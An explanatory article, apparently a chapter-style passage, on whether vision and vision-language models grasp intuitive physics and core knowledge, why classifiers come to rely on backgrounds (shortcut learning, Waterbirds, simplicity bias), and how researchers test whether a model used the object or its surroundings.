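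The high score on IntPhys did not carry over to more realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used a game engine to make 1,416 photorealistic videos, each about ten seconds long, that test permanence, solidity, continuity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either rolls straight on or changes course. Rolling straight on is possible only when the path is clear, and changing course is possible only when it is blocked. A model therefore can't tell whether a video is possible from the ball's motion or the bricks alone.

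Three people judged each video after watching ten plausible ones. Their majority verdict was right for 96% of the main set and 92% of a separate set whose answers Bordes and colleagues keep private. The best model on the main set, V-JEPA 2, scored 58%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 56% and the original V-JEPA at 54%. If anything, the main-set scores overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported each one's best result.

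These scores don't prove that the models lack the principles. The new videos hide objects for longer, often because the camera turns away, and the video models can process only a small number of frames at once. A model that no longer has any information about an object has no basis for predicting its return, even if it has learned that objects persist. But limited memory can't fully explain the results for Gemini, which takes in longer stretches of video and still got only 64% on the easiest scenes. The newest models in the comparison date from the first half of 2025, so later ones may also do better.

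### Asking the models in words

Researchers can test a VLM by asking it questions. For *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,503 multiple-choice questions about images and videos, covering 12 abilities that children develop at different ages. They put the questions to 230 models, the newest from early 2025, and to 20 people recruited online. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the abilities.

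| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 92 | 97 | 98 |
| Understanding intentions | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 78 | 85 |
| Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Object permanence | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Seeing from another's viewpoint | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Average over all 12 | 87 | 69 | 75 |

The first two rows correspond roughly to functionality and intent on Zhu and colleagues' list. Both models already did slightly better than people on these rows, so the gap has closed, at least on questions like these. A language model can learn about the uses of tools and the reasons for actions from text because people often write about them. People have much less reason to write that a ball under a cup is still there.

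The order in which children acquire abilities does not reliably predict which ones a given model will do badly on. Li and colleagues conclude that models do well on abilities that children acquire late and badly on those they acquire early. GPT-4o and o1 fit that pattern, but some other models in the same comparison show nearly the opposite. QVQ-72B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, got 83% of the viewpoint questions right and only 31% of those about intentions.

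Making models larger may not close the remaining gaps. For seven of the nine earlier abilities, accuracy rose significantly less with model size than for the most advanced ones, and it fell on viewpoint questions as models got larger. Reasoning models did no better than their ordinary counterparts on most abilities.

A wrong answer to a permanence question could have several causes. In one type of question, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The model may fail because it doesn't expect the ball to persist, or because it loses track of the right cup. It may also have the relevant knowledge but not apply it. When Li and colleagues added a short description of the concept to the prompt, average accuracy rose by more than 6%, although the description contained no information about the particular image. They suggest that the description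 helps the model retrieve something it has already learned.

A model can also answer correctly without judging what the picture shows. For 45 of the questions, Li and colleagues made a second version with an altered image that reverses the right answer. One original question shows a bridge that looks narrower in the distance but isn't. A model may get it right only because its training data contained many such pictures. If so, it will give the same answer to the altered picture and be wrong. Several models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions. Li and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when the usual correlation is broken. Most models did better than chance on both versions, so shortcuts explain only part of their success. But almost none did equally well on both, whereas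 people did.

### Explaining what is odd

Zhu and colleagues' picture showed an ordinary scene, but common sense can also be tested with scenes that defy it. WHOOPS!, a benchmark that Nitzan Bitton-Guetta and colleagues released in 2023, consists of pictures that designers made with image generators, such as Albert Einstein holding a smartphone. One of its tasks is to explain what is wrong with the picture. In this example, a model has to recognise Einstein and the phone, and know that he died long before smartphones existed.

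The models of 2023 did far worse than people. But a language model explained the oddity much more often when given a person's description of the picture than when given an automatic caption. The language model had the knowledge about Einstein, but the caption often left out details it needed. Visual Riddles, a follow-up from 2024, contains questions that require combining a small visual clue with everyday knowledge, and models again did much worse than people. Both sets of results are too old to show what current VLMs can do.

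These tests measure whether a model can report an oddity when asked for one. A model that can do so might still overlook the same oddity when asked something else, such as how many legs an animal has.

### Models that know enough but see too little

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed *BabyVision* to measure visual skill with as little reliance on knowledge as possible. They discarded images that contained a lot of text or required familiarity with a particular culture. The tasks in its 388 questions include following a tangled line from a piece of rubbish to the right bin, picking the piece that fits a gap, and counting the blocks in a pile. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

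Children of four ages, 20 in each group, took a shorter, 20-question version of the test. Most models scored lower than the average three-year-old. Gemini scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The comparison with particular ages is approximate, because all the children came from one school and 20 questions are too few for a precise ranking. The gap between the models and adults on the full test is much more certain.

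Because the test needs so little background knowledge, it is weak evidence that models lack common sense. It is better evidence of the other fault described earlier, in which a system extracts too little from the image. Counting blocks is a partial exception, because a viewer has to infer that hidden blocks support the visible ones. Adults got all of these questions right, while the best model got 20.5% right.

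Chen and colleagues think VLMs struggle because they compress what they see into something like words, which are poorly suited to describing the exact curve of a line. They support this with examples of written reasoning in which a model describes a route through the tangle and switches to the wrong line at a crossing. They also had three image generators draw the answers to 280 of the questions instead of putting them into words. The best generator got 18.3%, and none solved a single maze. The generators are different models from the VLMs, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but it suggests that having to answer in words isn't the only obstacle.

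Scores on this test seem to be rising quickly. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 68.5% for Kimi K2.6, a later model from Moonshot AI. This score may not be comparable with the earlier ones, because it was reported by Moonshot and developers can raise such scores by, for example, letting the model crop and enlarge the image.

Another test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. As in Dubey and colleagues' game, the player gets no instructions and must discover the goal by acting. The designers intended the games to require only core knowledge, such as the idea that a group of coloured cells is an object. People can solve all of the games, but the best models scored below 1% at release. Models released since then may score differently. Because the games consist of coarse grids of colour, even a perfect score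 wouldn't show that a model can follow a ball behind a wall in a realistic video.

The original complaint is therefore no longer true in general. Models have largely acquired the knowledge that people readily put into words, about what things are for and why people do what they do. The best evidence of a remaining gap concerns exact shapes and paths, and objects that move, disappear from view or have to be imagined from another side. The evidence on hidden objects and viewpoints comes from models released in 2025 or earlier.

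### Must the knowledge be built in?

The results on video also bear on an older dispute about whether these expectations are innate. Supporters of the core knowledge hypothesis point out that monkeys, crows and even chicks share some of them with infants, which suggests that they evolved. If so, it may make sense to build them into machines too. Some researchers have done this with programs that represent objects in three-dimensional space and simulate what will happen next, much as a game engine does. Lake and colleagues consider this approach promising because the same simulator can predict whether a tower of blocks will fall and what would happen if the blocks were made of ice or someone bumped the table. They contrast it with PhysNet, a network that matched people at judging from photographs whether small towers would fall, but needed at least 100,000 training scenes for that single judgement.

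Others prefer to build in as little as possible and let a general-purpose network learn by predicting video, pixel by pixel. V-JEPA is a compromise. Its designers had it predict an abstract description of the scene but let training determine what that description contains. Garrido and colleagues conclude from its scores that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge.

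The evidence from machines supports that conclusion well, within limits. V-JEPA learned to distinguish possible from impossible events in simple scenes without being told what an object is. The exact training task mattered little. Hiding random pixels instead of a large block lowered accuracy on IntPhys by only about five points. The choice of videos mattered more. Training on instructional videos worked best, while training on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing or uncovering something, left the model almost at chance.

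But V-JEPA failed on the more realistic videos of IntPhys 2, so it is unclear how general its understanding is. Solidity is a particular problem because infants seem to expect it at two months, while V-JEPA had not reliably learned it from far more footage. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that the clips the model processes, typically three to four seconds long, may be too short. They also consider whether a learner has to handle objects to understand how they interact. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, raises the same doubt about learning from visual data alone.

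Whether infants learn these principles or are born with them is a separate question that a model can't settle. At most, a model can show that a certain amount of experience is enough for some learner. One version of V-JEPA, trained on only 128 hours of different footage, scored above 70% on every IntPhys property tested. A baby awake for eight hours a day has had that much experience after 16 days. However, the model went through the footage roughly 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video, while a baby sees each moment once. The footage also came from tutorials, whose makers tend to point the camera at whatever matters. Garrido and colleagues propose training on video recorded from an infant's point of view. This would make the comparison fairer, but it would still leave out what babies learn by touching, dropping and throwing things.

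## Why do trained networks come to rely on an object's surroundings?

The choice of training photographs affects what an image classifier learns, much as the choice of videos strongly affected what V-JEPA learned about physics. Most photographs of cows show them in fields. Training rewards a classifier for using anything in the image that helps predict the label, so a classifier trained on these photographs can come to rely on the grass.

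Patterns that hold in a collection of images but not everywhere else are a form of dataset bias, which the computer-vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros examined in 2011. Some of these patterns come from nature, as when photographs of cows show grass because cows graze. Others come from how people collected the images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and could then base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. Collecting more images rarely solves the problem, because most new photographs of cows would also show grass.

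An object's surroundings are often a good guide to what it is. People were almost five times as accurate at naming tiny objects when they saw the whole photograph. A network that Zhang and colleagues built to process an object and its context in parallel named the smallest objects 2.5 times as accurately with the whole photograph as with the object alone. For the largest objects, the photograph made almost no difference. A network that ignored context completely would lose this benefit, so the problem is relying on context too much or in the wrong situations.

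### Cows and camels

Suppose a training set contains 500 cows, 95% of them standing on grass, and 500 camels, 95% of them standing on sand. Suppose also that the network can extract one cue from the animal's shape, and that this cue identifies the animal correctly 90% of the time, regardless of the ground. The 1,000 animals then divide as follows.

| | Shape cue right | Shape cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
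| Usual ground | 855 | 95 |
| Unusual ground | 45 | 5 |

Grass favours "cow" by 19 to 1, and a cow-like shape favours it by 9 to 1. The logarithms of these odds are 2.94 and 2.20, and a classifier that follows Bayes' rule adds them when the cues agree and subtracts them when they conflict. It therefore follows the ground whenever the two cues conflict. This is the best policy for these images, because the ground is right in 95 of the 140 conflicts.

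The classifier labels 95% of the animals correctly, but it gets every cow on sand wrong. If it is used in a place where both animals are equally common on grass and sand, its accuracy falls to 50%. A classifier that used only shape would still be 90% accurate there. The first classifier weighed the evidence correctly for its training images, but the background's 19 to 1 odds don't hold in the new place.

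Training would still favour it. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the right label). The loss is 0.33 with shape alone, 0.20 with ground alone and 0.12 with both. Adding shape to ground changes only the classifier's confidence here, not its answers. With ground alone, the classifier always gives its answer a probability of 95%. With both cues, this rises to 99% when they agree and falls to 68% when they conflict.

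The result is this stark because the shape cue is equally strong in every image. In real photographs, some views show the animal much more clearly than others, and a clear view can outweigh the ground, as the sharp photograph of the drill outweighed the bathroom. If shape were right 97% of the time in every image, it would outweigh the ground whenever the two conflicted.

### Worst-group accuracy and Waterbirds

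Failing on cows on sand has little effect on overall accuracy because there are only 25 such images. Researchers therefore often group the test images by label and surroundings and calculate the accuracy for each group. There are four groups here. The lowest accuracy among them is called the worst-group accuracy, and it is 0% for the classifier that relies on the ground and 90% for the one that uses only shape.

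Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset to study this reliance on backgrounds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). In the training images, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, appear on water, and 95% of landbirds appear on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which gives enough unusual pairings to measure accuracy reliably.

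They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to tell the two kinds of bird apart. After one pass through the training images, its average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of those images, was 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. This result is close to the cow and camel example. After 300 passes, the network labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

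Networks can also come to rely on cues other than the background. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. It was right 94.8% of the time on average, but only 41.1% of the time for the group it did worst on.

### When the object alone would be enough

In the cow and camel example, the ground provides information that the shape doesn't, so a classifier has to use it to be right as often as possible. But networks may rely on the ground even when a clear photograph of a cow leaves little doubt about the animal. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Simple rules tend to work well on new data, so researchers have often seen this bias as an advantage. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed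 that it can also make a network ignore good evidence.

One measure of a feature's simplicity is how complicated a boundary the classifier needs to use it. If all the bright images are camels and all the dark ones cows, a single threshold on brightness is enough. If the two animals alternate over five bands of brightness, the classifier needs four thresholds.

In one experiment, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label, but the digit was simpler. Four kinds of network learned the task perfectly. Pairing the digits with random photographs hardly changed the networks' outputs, but randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so it was capable of using them.

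Networks may learn to use the simpler feature even when it is less reliable. Shah and colleagues made artificial data with one simple feature that predicted the correct label 95% of the time and many complex features that always did. Small networks trained on all the features reached about 95% accuracy on new data, and randomising every complex feature did not change their performance. Trained without the simple feature, the same kinds of network reached 100%.

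Geirhos and colleagues suggest that one reason is cross-entropy loss, which encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. When the digit already makes the right label almost certain, the photograph can barely reduce the loss. They point out that animals do something similar. An animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts the food equally well.

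It is less certain how much simplicity bias explains in ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results apply more widely, and they assume that misleading features tend to be simple. That assumption is plausible for grass, which a network can recognise by colour and texture, but they didn't test it. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues note that researchers had demonstrated the bias on partly artificial images because their features are easier to specify. They define the bias rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. The bias may also do harm without an obvious misleading cue. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a network can do worse on one group than another just because that group is more complex to learn, even if both are equally common in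 the training data.

### Why exceptions are cheap to handle separately

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why trained models rely on the background even when the object is easy to use. In their test cases, the object fully determines the label, a simple boundary can separate the classes using the object alone, and the background matches the label only some of the time. They mainly studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results to get a score.

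With enough training, such a classifier approaches the one with the smallest weights that still scores every training example at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that separating the classes by the object alone takes larger weights as the number of training examples grows. They suspect that larger sets contain more rare, difficult examples, perhaps a cow seen from behind.

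A classifier that uses only shape has to separate all 1,000 animals that way, including those that are hard to tell apart by shape. If it also uses the ground, that second cue helps it classify the hard cases among the 950 animals on their usual ground, and only the 50 exceptions depend entirely on shape. Few of those 50 are hard cases, so using both cues takes smaller weights in total. The classifier therefore gives some weight to the ground, even though shape alone could have separated every example.

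Nagarajan and colleagues prove limits on how much weight it gives. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to separate only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed for all the examples, and let the ground count as +1 or −1. Then

1 − 2√*r* ≤ weight on the ground ≤ 1/*r* − 1

If the exceptions need weights as large as the whole set does, *r* is 1 and the upper limit is zero, so the ground adds nothing in favour of its usual animal. If the exceptions need weights only a hundredth as large, the weight on the ground is at least 0.8. Moving an animal from its usual ground to the other then shifts its score by at least 1.6, enough to reverse the answer for any animal whose score was on the right side by only 1.

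The number of exceptions also matters because of how training begins. Every example starts with about the same loss, so each changes the weights by about the same amount. If 95% of the animals are on their usual ground, 95% of these changes raise the weight on the ground and 5% lower it. Later steps could undo the net increase, but they get smaller as the loss falls. In the cases that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, the ground's influence relative to that of shape shrinks only with the logarithm of training time. Falling to half its level at step 1,000 would take until roughly step 1,000,000.

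Researchers tested whether neural networks rely more on a cue when it matches the label more often. They made two copies of each training image, adding a cue, such as a line in a particular colour, that matched the label in one copy but not in the other. Because half the cues didn't match, the cue didn't help predict the label. They then repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Networks trained on this new set relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced set, although both sets contained the same pictures in different proportions.

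The proofs apply to linear classifiers, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure of this kind. But their results show that a network can come to rely on the ground even when the object is neither ambiguous nor hard to learn.

### Does a larger network help?

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that a larger network can rely more on the ground, even though it has the capacity to learn what cows look like from every side. They varied the size of the model and gave more weight to images from the small groups during training, so that all four groups counted equally.

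On the photographs of celebrities, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the images in the worst group, but this error rose above 60% for networks large enough to fit every training image. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for every model that fitted all the training images. The larger models still made fewer errors on average.

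Sagawa and colleagues attribute larger models' worse performance on the smallest groups to memorisation. A small model can't memorise all the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, so it has to learn a rule that also works for them, based on the bird itself. A large model can use the background for most images and memorise the rest. It then labels the 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly but has learned little that helps it label new ones. In simulations, larger models stopped doing worse on the smallest groups when all the groups were equally large, or when the misleading feature was uninformative.

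Without the extra weight on small groups, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so these results don't mean that size itself causes the reliance. Larger size made that correction less effective. The models were also small by current standards. On ordinary photographs, greater capability seems to have mixed effects. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, compared 32 networks and found that the more capable ones more often identified an image from its background alone, but also coped better when the background was removed or replaced.

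### Is a shortcut a mistake?

Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut learning" for this reliance on cues that fail elsewhere. In their simplest example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to go by position, and when the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing. People would normally go by shape, but nothing in the training images shows that shape is the right cue. A test on similar images wouldn't reveal which rule the network had learned, since both would get every answer right.

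A shortcut is arguably an error only relative to the task the researcher had in mind. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If a classifier only has to sort photographs from the same source as its training images, it should use the ground, because with shape alone it would get 100 of the cows and camels wrong instead of 50.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show that some reliance on the background can be useful even when the label depends only on the object, apart from random noise. They measure the reliance by replacing the object and keeping the background, for example by putting a truck in front of the sea that was behind a boat:

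reliance = covariance between the model's output for the altered image and the label of the original

Bombari and Mondelli study linear regression with regularisation, a penalty on large weights that often reduces errors on new data. Without the penalty, and with enough data, the model doesn't rely on the background on average. But they prove that the penalty that gives the lowest error on new images of the same kind also makes the model rely on the background. A developer who tunes a model for the best ordinary test score may therefore unintentionally increase this reliance.

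The objection is right that the training images alone can't show that using the ground is a mistake, but it is much weaker once we know where people will use the classifier. Someone who wants to find cows on a beach needs the answer to depend on the animal, so a 95% score on photographs of fields and deserts is little help. The objection also doesn't apply to the networks that relied on a feature with 95% accuracy over features with 100%, because they did worse than they could have on the same kind of data they were trained on.

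### A second source in vision-language models

A VLM can learn the same habits from images through its vision encoder, and its language model adds language priors. Language models can also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe how BERT, an early language model, beat chance at choosing the correct line of argument in one dataset by detecting words such as "not".

When people write how many legs a dog has, the number is probably "four" far more often than any other. Suppose it is "four" 99 times out of 100. The log-odds are then 4.6, compared with 2.94 for the ground in the cow and camel example, and a model that followed Bayes' rule would give a different number only if the evidence from the picture favored it by more than 99 to 1. The true proportion is hard to guess, since people rarely write that a dog has four legs and may mention the number because one is missing.

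Later training on images and text together doesn't necessarily correct this expectation. If nearly every question about a dog's legs comes with a picture of a four-legged dog, a model that counts the legs and one that always answers "four" will nearly always give the same answer, so training hardly favours counting. Adding pictures of three-legged dogs to the vision encoder's training data might help the encoder represent the missing leg, but it wouldn't change what the language model had already learned from text.

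## How can one tell whether a model used the object or its surroundings?

A right answer about an ordinary photograph doesn't reveal how the model reached it. Researchers therefore change the picture and check whether the answer changes too.

A photograph shows a cow standing in a meadow with all four legs visible. An image classifier labels it "cow", and a VLM asked how many legs the cow has answers "four". Both are right, but the classifier may have relied on the grass, and the VLM may have recalled that cows have four legs instead of counting them. The table lists nine ways to check.

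| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | No cow | The meadow | Whether the meadow is enough to get the answer "cow" |
| Object only | Plain black instead of the meadow | The cow | Whether the cow is enough |
| Swapped background | A street instead of the meadow | The cow | Whether a misleading background changes the answer |
| Moved object | The cow's position | The cow's pixels | Whether the answer depends on where the cow is |
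| One edited fact | A fifth leg | The rest of the picture, the question | Whether the VLM reports on this cow or on cows in general |
| Blurred region | Blur over the legs | The rest of the picture, the question | Whether the leg count depends on the legs |
| No image | No picture at all | The question | What the question alone suggests |
| Sorted photographs | Other photographs, of cows on beaches | The label "cow" | Whether accuracy holds up outside the usual setting |
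| Attribution map | Nothing | The picture and the model | Which pixels a method credits with the answer |

Almost all of these tests also change something the tester wanted to keep the same, and much of the skill in testing is controlling for those changes.

### Separating the cow from the meadow

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used the first three tests on image classifiers. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, sorted them into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle, and made several altered versions of each. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. If a classifier does better than that on pictures without the object, the backgrounds must contain useful information, but this doesn't show that the classifier relies on the background when the object is visible.

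Removing an object completely is hard. If a tester blacks out only a cow's pixels, the outline of the hole still shows that it was a cow. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that identified the object in 56% of pictures with object-shaped holes, but in only 34% when a black rectangle covered it. Some of this difference may arise because an object-shaped hole leaves more of the background visible.

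A rectangle still shows how big the object was. Xiao and colleagues trained another network only on objects against plain black, so it could not learn about backgrounds, but it was still right on about 23% of the background-only pictures, twice the rate of guessing. Letting a program paint in the missing area is also unsafe, because a program that has learned what usually sits on flowers may put back an insect that the tester has just removed. To avoid this, the researchers filled some of the rectangles with a repeated strip of the surrounding background.

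A classifier shown only the cow, on a black background, may fail because it rarely saw such pictures in training, not because the meadow is missing. An empty background may not be neutral for people either, as Davenport and Potter's results with pictures on plain white suggested.

Swapping the background avoids the void, but the cow may now have rough edges or a fringe of its old grass. Xiao and colleagues controlled for this by pasting each object onto two kinds of new background. One came from another picture of the same class, which for the cow would be a different meadow. The other came from a class chosen at random. Both versions have pasting artefacts, so the researchers compared them with each other:

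background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

The ResNet-50 correctly classified 96% of the original pictures and 90% of those given a new background from the same class. Without this same-class control, a tester would have mistakenly attributed that 6-point drop to misleading backgrounds.

The altered versions can also help show whether a network relied on the background in a single picture. Suppose it recognises the cow in the original, fails when the cow stands in front of a random background, and answers "cow" when only the meadow is left. Xiao and colleagues then conclude that it needed the background to get the original right. The result depends partly on which random background is chosen, since some may be more confusing than others. They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. This measures a classifier's worst-case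 vulnerability, which can differ greatly from how often an ordinary change of scene causes a mistake.

### Putting the cow somewhere unusual

A tester can also move the same cut-out cow around a picture. Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment like this by Amir Rosenfeld and colleagues, who pasted objects from one photograph into another and ran object detectors, programs that find and label each object in an image. The detectors could respond differently to the same object depending on where it was and make new mistakes about other objects in the picture.

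The cow's pixels stay the same, so its appearance can't explain a change in the answer. But a new position may violate several of Biederman's relations at once. A cow pasted into the sky lacks support, and one pasted onto the horizon is far too big. The tester has to vary the relations separately to find out which ones matter. The cow may also cover something the model had been using.

Real photographs avoid the problems of pasting. The tester sorts them into cows on grass and cows elsewhere, then compares the model's accuracy on each group, often reporting the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. But the tester has little control over how else the groups differ. The cows on beaches may be farther away, in harsher light or lying down. ObjectNet, a collection that Andrei Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, shows objects against unusual backgrounds but also from unfamiliar angles, so either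 could cause low accuracy on it.

Unusual photographs are also rare, so accuracy measured on them is imprecise. If a classifier correctly identifies the cow in 15 of 25 photographs of cows on beaches, its true accuracy on such pictures could plausibly be from about 40% to 77%.

### Changing one fact

Checking whether the VLM counted the legs takes a different test, in which the tester leaves the cow in its meadow and adds a leg. In *CounterCount*, an image generator makes an ordinary picture and then changes how many there are of one thing in it, keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. The researchers check each pair by hand and ask the VLM the same question about both pictures.

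Two measures summarise the results:

paired accuracy drop = accuracy on ordinary images − accuracy on counterfactual images

bias rate = answers that give the usual fact ÷ all answers to counterfactual images

Here are four imaginary VLMs, each tested on 100 pairs.

| How the VLM answers | Ordinary: right | Edited: right | Edited: usual number | Edited: other wrong number | Drop (points) | Bias rate |
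|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 90 | 90 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4% |
| Recalls the usual number | 90 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Counts half the time, recalls half the time | 90 | 45 | 47 | 8 | 45 | 47% |
| Counts, but the edits confuse it | 90 | 45 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 10% |

All four get 90 ordinary pictures right, because the usual number is also the correct one. Even perfect accuracy on ordinary images therefore can't show whether a model used the image or recalled the usual number. The VLMs that Vo and colleagues tested scored perfectly on 66 unaltered images, which confirmed that they had the background knowledge of the subjects that the experiment required. But this doesn't show that the models could count, because a VLM that only recalled the usual numbers would have scored just as well.

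The last two imaginary VLMs have the same drop for different reasons, which is why the bias rate is needed too. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 300 image pairs, uses a related measure, the share of wrong answers, rather than of all answers, that give the usual fact. This share is 85% for the VLM that recalls half the time and 18% for the one that the edits confuse. In a question with four options, a model that picked at random among the three wrong ones would score 33%, so even a fairly high share may mean little. The share can also make a good model look bad. A VLM that makes two mistakes in 100 answers, both giving the usual number, has a share of 100% but a bias rate of 2%.

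The drop in accuracy can also mislead, because a model that does badly on ordinary images has less accuracy to lose. A drop from 50% to 20% is smaller than one from 90% to 50%, but it removes 60% of the original accuracy instead of 44%. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the drop as a fraction of ordinary accuracy.

A drop in accuracy from ordinary to altered images can mislead if the wording of the question favours one answer. Chen and colleagues asked yes/no questions such as whether a chicken has two wings and not six. The answer is "yes" for the ordinary chicken and "no" for the altered one. A model that always said "yes" would have a drop of 100 points, and one that always said "no" would have a drop of minus 100, though neither had used the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the altered images (90.3%) than on the ordinary ones (87.7%), and Chen and colleagues suspect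 that some models lean towards "no" when a question mentions something odd. *CounterCount* leaves out yes/no questions because VLMs tend to answer "yes".

A high bias rate does not prove that knowledge overruled the picture, because a VLM that overlooks the cow's fifth leg will also answer "four". Larger edits make it easier to distinguish these two causes. If the cow has seven legs, a VLM that misses one will answer "six", while one that recalls the usual number will answer "four". *CounterCount* includes some edits of this size, such as a giraffe with five heads. Researchers can also use linear probes to test whether the model's internal vectors encode the extra leg.

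An edited image may not clearly show the intended change. A fifth leg half hidden behind another could pass for a tail or a shadow, so Vo and colleagues reviewed every generated image and rejected the doubtful ones. Image generators also have priors, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings when the researchers asked for an Audi logo with five. The researchers made the flags and game boards with code, which gave them exact control over those images.

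A test question can be flawed even when the picture is clear. In one *CDH-Bench* question, Chen and colleagues ask models what is unusual about a pair of hands, and they use the same question for a picture of ordinary hands. The correct option for the ordinary hands is that both have five fingers, although the question implies that something is wrong with them.

### Hiding the evidence

The tester can also blur the legs instead of changing them, then ask for the number again. If the VLM still answers "four", that isn't necessarily a fault, because an observer who follows Bayes' rule would have only the prior to rely on and would also answer "four". But the observer should be less sure than before, so the tester needs to measure confidence as well as accuracy.

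Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, did this with yes/no questions about whether a certain object is in the picture. They calculated a margin from the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

margin = ln(probability of "yes") − ln(probability of "no")

Suppose a VLM gives "yes" a probability of 98% when the cow is visible and 60% when the tester blacks it out. The log-odds margin falls from 3.9 to 0.4, but the answer remains "yes", so a score based on answers alone would not show the change.

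Lan and colleagues blacked out either the object's exact pixels or a whole box around it. Blacking out the exact pixels leaves the outline, so a model asked whether there is a cow in the picture could sensibly answer "yes". They also had an image generator replace the object with something unrelated. If a refrigerator replaces the only cow, the right answer is clearly "no", so replacement is a stricter test than either kind of blackout.

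The stage at which the tester removes the evidence also matters. Lan and colleagues deleted some of the vectors that the vision encoder passes to the language model. They point out that the encoder may already have mixed information between patches, so deleting the vector for a patch with a leg in it may not remove all the information about the leg. Altering the picture itself avoids this problem.

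The opposite test keeps the legs sharp and blurs everything else. *CounterCount* uses this test on counterfactual images to make the subject harder to recognise while leaving the parts countable. If a VLM then counts the parts correctly in more images, recognising the subject probably contributed to its mistakes. The blur can't hide the subject completely, since a hoof suggests a hoofed animal. Removing more of the image would make it unclear whether all the legs belong to the same animal.

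If a model is asked "How many legs does this cow have?" without an image, its answer shows what it expects from the words alone. Its accuracy on such questions is less informative than the answers themselves. If "yes" is correct for half the questions in a test, a model that always says "yes" scores 50%, the same as one that guesses, even though it has a strong expectation. A high score without images shows that the questions are too easy to answer from text, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the image when it has one.

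### Attribution maps

An attribution map colours each part of a picture by its estimated contribution to the model's answer. For a picture of a cow in a meadow, one common method calculates how much the model's score for "cow" would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the map highlights the grass but not the cow, the model may be relying on the meadow.

Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used such maps in 2019 to examine a classifier that seemed to recognise horses well. The maps highlighted a copyright tag that appeared in the corner of many horse photographs in the training data. This made the tag a possible cause, and the researchers confirmed its effect by adding it to a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled a horse.

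Maps can also look convincing when they explain very little. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which erased what the networks had learned. The maps should have changed completely, but with some popular methods they hardly changed. A neat outline of the cow may therefore reflect the edges in the photograph rather than anything the classifier has learned about cows.

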